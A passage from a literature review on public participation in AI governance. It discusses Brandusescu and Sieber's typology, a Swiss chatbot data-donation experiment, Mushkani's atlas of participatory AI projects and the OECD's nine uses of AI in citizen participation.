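Critics of broad participation can also argue that most people do not understand AI well enough to make decisions about it. Brandusescu and Sieber answer that participants do not need to be technical experts, because they bring their own experience and expertise. In Brandusescu and Reia's collection, Mich Spieler of Montreal's Centre for Community Organizations calls the claim that affected communities lack technological literacy a "smokescreen" that adds to their marginalisation.

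The school canteen case supports this reply only in part. Parents did not have to understand facial recognition to ask why children should pay for lunch by having their faces scanned. The council's consent forms used terms like "AES 256", an encryption standard, and the ICO blamed the council for families' likely confusion. But it took specialists to establish that the council had not settled on a legal basis for using the data and could not justify keeping it for years after a pupil left.

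Lay people therefore need access to experts who do not work for the system's owner. Brandusescu and Sieber propose independent audits of AI systems, funded by a trust into which companies would pay part of their profits. They present the audits as a tool of accountability, but an assembly deciding whether to withdraw a system would need much the same information.

### Will organised groups dominate?

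Any open process favours people with time, money and a cause. Black (2025), in *Canada Needs Independent Researchers to Get AI Policy Right*, warns that AI companies could have flooded the government's consultation with fake submissions because people could answer anonymously. She recommends verifying contributors' identities, without necessarily publishing their names, and sorting submissions by type of contributor.

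Brandusescu and Sieber acknowledge that money often shapes the agenda of such forums, and their main answer is to pay participants. Payment helps a cleaner who would otherwise lose a day's wages, but it does less to counter the influence of a company that can employ full-time lobbyists. This is partly why they also want governments to disclose corporate lobbying on AI.

Campaign groups can dominate too, and they do not always agree with the people they speak for. This is a problem for Sieber's argument about raw political power, because such power goes to whoever organises best. Residents frightened by a series of burglaries might organise to demand facial recognition on their streets, while the people it would most often misidentify might be too few or too wary of the police to organise against it. The residents' campaign would be actionable and might well shock the city council. Citizens'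 assemblies offer some protection, because organisers usually choose members by lottery, which gives people who belong to no group a chance to be heard.

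## How have other researchers used the typology?

Two later papers, one about transparency and one about donating data, use the review mainly for its idea of meaningful participation. Only the paper about donating data mentions any of the other four themes.

### A standard for transparency

Murray-Rust and colleagues cite the review when they explain civic AI, meaning AI in city services and in the decisions behind them. They write that participation can be meaningful or tokenistic, and that meaningful participation draws on people's lived experience in the design of AI systems. An even stronger form gives marginalised communities ways to investigate, contest, influence "or even dismantle" a system.

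On this account, participation can be meaningful without giving anyone the power to stop a system. A workshop might count as meaningful if developers listened to benefit claimants and rewrote a confusing form, even if the claimants could not get the software withdrawn. Brandusescu and Sieber go further and ask for public influence over bans and withdrawals. The citation comes at the end of the passage, so the two levels may come from either the review itself or Murray-Rust and colleagues.

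Murray-Rust and colleagues also cite the review for the claim that much of the literature is reluctant to deal explicitly with political power. "Reluctant" suggests that authors avoid the subject, which goes a little beyond the statement in the review's abstract that they "seemed not to challenge the status quo".

They then apply these ideas to transparency. In their view, information about a system is meaningful only if it is technically possible to produce, connects with people's lives, and is something people can act on. Freedom-of-information requests are one of their examples. Many residents find the procedure and the reply opaque, but a committed group can use the same procedure to get information it cares about.

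They also report Walmsley's (2021) argument that people can contest a decision without fully understanding how a system made it. This makes the opacity of AI, one of the obstacles that Sieber and colleagues name, less of a barrier. For example, a claimant who knows that her recorded income is wrong can demand a correction without knowing how the model weighs income. Such appeals are not enough to dismantle a system, though, because each one leaves it in place to decide the next case.

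### The Swiss data donation experiment

Wildemann and Ambach summarise three of the five themes: participation as a consequence of automating government, as a process shaped by AI, and as a technocratic way of building trust. They leave out quantification. They read the review as calling for meaningful participation, which they say should let citizens "exercise control over AI systems". They then present data donation as this kind of participation.

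In a survey in January and early February 2026, adults living in Switzerland put at least two questions about ballot initiatives to a chatbot built on Apertus, an open-source Swiss language model. They were then asked to donate the anonymised conversation for training an open-source model.

Wildemann and Ambach randomly assigned participants to four groups to test whether more information or more control would make people more willing to donate. One group saw only a short text. Another also saw a "data nutrition label", a graphic based on food labels, with facts about the model's makers, data sources and privacy protection. A third got a consent dashboard that let them choose how much to share, for what purposes, and where and how long the data would be stored. The fourth group got both the label and the dashboard.

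| What participants saw | Participants | Share who donated |
|---|---|---|
| Short text only | 50 | 90.0% |
| Label | 53 | 90.6% |
| Dashboard | 45 | 93.3% |
| Label and dashboard | 57 | 93.0% |
| All groups | 205 | 91.7% |

Neither the label nor the dashboard had a detectable effect. But only 17 people declined, so neither could have raised the rate much.

A further, Bayesian test by Wildemann and Ambach counts against a large effect but not a small one, so their conclusion that the effects are absent is too strong. The test compares "no effect" with an alternative in which every donation rate from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely in each group, and large differences would be common under that alternative. Their estimate for the dashboard is compatible with anything from about half to four times the odds of donating.

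People who saw the label did not feel significantly better informed than people who did not, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effects of greater transparency. The dashboard did make people feel more in control, with an average score of 4.84 out of 6, compared with 4.35 for those without it.

The donation was also simulated. Participants thought the request was real until the end, when the researchers told them that no conversations had been stored. Some may have found it awkward to refuse a project presented as academic research in support of Swiss democracy. About half the participants came through LinkedIn, university networks and personal contacts. The 91.7 per cent is therefore a poor guide to how many Swiss residents would give their political questions to a company.

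### Does donating data give people control?

Donors do have some control, since they choose whether to share their data. Residents don't get that choice when planners scrape their social media posts. The dashboard also lets donors set terms. Of the 102 participants who saw it, 67.6 per cent allowed only academic research and 59.8 per cent wanted their data deleted once the research had served its purpose.

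If enough people donated questions, their donations would also help determine what the chatbot does well. Wildemann and Ambach argue that invented questions don't reflect what voters are unsure about or how Swiss German speakers phrase things, so developers who rely on them may build for imagined needs.

One reason to call this quantification is that donors supply material for a system to learn from. The dashboard covers the data but not the model, and donors don't decide what counts as a good answer or whether a chatbot should explain ballots to voters at all. Someone who thinks it shouldn't can only decline to donate. Even a mass refusal might not stop the developers, since Wildemann and Ambach mention newer methods that need only a little human data to generate synthetic material.

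Quantification describes the experiment better. Wildemann and Ambach conclude that the dashboard let residents define the terms of their contribution, which is a smaller claim than control over an AI system. The influence donors do have would also be uneven, because a model trained on such donations would learn more from the questions of young graduates. In the experiment, each step up in education multiplied the odds of donating by about 1.5, and older people were less likely to donate than younger ones.

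People who supply data can have more influence if they also help decide what to measure. *The urban right to AI*, Mushkani's (2026) doctoral thesis in planning, describes a two-year project with 30 community organisations on images of public spaces. The communities proposed 634 concepts, from which the project derived six criteria. Participants then compared pairs of images on these criteria, and Mushkani used the comparisons to adjust an image generator. In a later workshop, residents compared the adjusted generator with the original 2,100 times. They preferred the adjusted one 700 times and the original 300 times, and were neutral 1,100 times. Mushkani argues that the neutral answers should inform governance and that developers should not force them into a preference.

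This is still quantification, but the participants helped choose what to count. Donors to a civic chatbot could gain a comparable role by jointly controlling the licence for their data. According to Mushkani's *Voices in the Loop* (2026), communities already have authority over licensing and use in some Indigenous language technologies.

### Other citations, and planning research

Two chapters of a 2026 book on AI and democracy cite "Sieber et al. 2024", which could be the typology or the companion review, as both first appeared that year. In one, Mariani and colleagues cite it for AI's potential to make democracy more efficient, inclusive and responsive, and for the risk that opacity will widen the divide between experts and the public. They credit it with the view that citizens should help create the digital tools for participation as well as join the discussions. The book's opening chapter,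 *Introducing AI-Enhanced Democracy* (Mariani, Edmond and colleagues, 2026), cites it on the need for new models of civic engagement and on unequal access to technology. The article *Artificial intelligence and civic engagement in the European Union* lists a work by the same team in its references.

The passages in the two chapters cite the team's work as background and don't use the five themes. They show that authors can cite the work in support of AI's promise as well as in criticism of it.

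None of the citing works discussed here is a planning study, although planners are an obvious audience for the typology, which appeared in a journal of urban analytics and emphasises cities. *Voices in the Loop*, by Mushkani, who has a doctorate in planning and works in Montreal, as Sieber does, covers much of the same ground and discusses Arnstein's ladder but cites neither review. One reference list is too little evidence to conclude that planners have ignored the typology.

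Murray-Rust and colleagues, Wildemann and Ambach, and Mariani and colleagues all cite Sieber and colleagues' work without disputing it, and none of them test whether another team would sort the same articles into the same themes. Their citations are therefore evidence that other researchers find the ideas useful, but not that the classification is reliable.

### The OECD's nine uses of AI

Two other classifications from 2026 cover different subjects. One, in the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026), lists nine uses of AI in citizen participation, based on earlier literature and 50 cases from 22 countries.

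| Use of AI | Example |
|---|---|
| Information development | Swindon's council turns technical documents into an easy-to-read format |
| Sense-making | Cambridge's council analyses residents' comments on a design code |
| Translation | The Conference on the Future of Europe takes contributions in 24 languages |
| Transcription | Lugano collects spoken views on self-driving vehicles |
| Virtual assistance | A chatbot in Bogotá helps residents use the city's participation platform |
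| Moderation | The Slovak president's office shields its social media accounts from hate speech |
| Facilitation | Software shares out speaking time among 514 Chileans discussing pensions and healthcare |
| Simulation | Helsinki residents visualise new uses for three streets |
| Participation architecture | The open-source platform Polis maps the opinions of over 18,000 people in a Finnish consultation |

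These are all forms of participation through AI, which the review mostly covers in one theme and the OECD divides into several categories. The OECD also distinguishes the "front office", where government deals with the public (for example, through a chatbot that answers residents' questions), from the "back office", where officials do internal work (for example, using software that helps civil servants analyse comments).

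An official choosing software will learn more from this typology than from the five themes, which are too general to help with such a choice. For example, the OECD reports that a British government consultation with 30,000 responses takes 25 analysts about three months. The government has developed a tool called Consult to find themes in the responses, and tested it on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. The tool sped up the review but struggled to identify themes that were missing from its results, so staff would still have to look for what it had missed.

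The typology's categories are more useful for asking what an organisation wants from participation. The OECD writes that participation is meant to reinforce public trust, which alone would come close to a technocracy of trust. But it also wants participation to affect policy and hold governments to their commitments, which is closer to meaningful participation. A city could buy translation software for either purpose, and the software would fall under the same one of the nine uses.

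The OECD acknowledges that its categories overlap and that its findings can't be generalised to all uses of AI in participation. Sense-making, virtual assistance and translation were the most common uses among its cases. The OECD also says that governments mostly adopt AI for participation ad hoc or in pilots, so an example in the table may not be an established practice.

### The "Voices in the Loop" atlas

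Mushkani's *Voices in the Loop* instead maps participation in AI. The atlas covers 131 projects, each with a documented way for affected people, their representatives or frontline workers to influence decisions about an AI system. It excludes tools that only help run a consultation, unless people also had a say in the tool itself, so most of the OECD's cases would probably not qualify.

Mushkani records each project's form of participation (its "tier" in the atlas), its participants, its methods and the stages at which people had a say. One project can count at several stages. The most common tiers are community-led projects (39), co-design (26) and participatory governance (22).

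| Stage | Projects with participation |
|---|---|
| Problem formulation | 85 |
| Governance | 72 |
| Evaluation | 57 |
| Data collection | 37 |
| Deployment | 33 |
| Design | 24 |
| Model training | 16 |
| Model development | 9 |

These counts are relevant to one of Adu-Daako and Sieber's tests, how early people enter. In about two-thirds of the projects, people helped to formulate the problem, which is early enough to question whether AI is the answer. Far fewer took part in building the model. The five themes can't provide these figures because they classify authors' ideas of what participation is and don't record when anyone took part.

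However, the atlas can't show how common early participation is in general. Mushkani warns that it is not a census. The searches were mainly in English and German, half of the projects are from North America and Europe, and well-documented projects were easier to find.

The entry rule also affects the results. Only six of the 131 projects are public consultations, but consultation may be more common than this suggests, because many consultations give people no documented influence over an AI system and so would be excluded. For the same reason, the atlas can't show whether most participation is tokenistic. It may also include some tokenistic projects, since an organisation can document a way for people to influence decisions and then ignore what they say. Mushkani gives 25 of the projects the lowest of three grades for evidence, but does not score the quality of participation.

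The five themes cover much of what the atlas excludes, such as service requests that a city counts as engagement, or ratings that only feed a model, so they are better for seeing how loosely people use the word "participation". They can also distinguish projects that the atlas codes alike. For example, two cities might both hold co-design workshops while they are still formulating the problem, one to share the decision with residents and the other to win their acceptance of a system it has already chosen.
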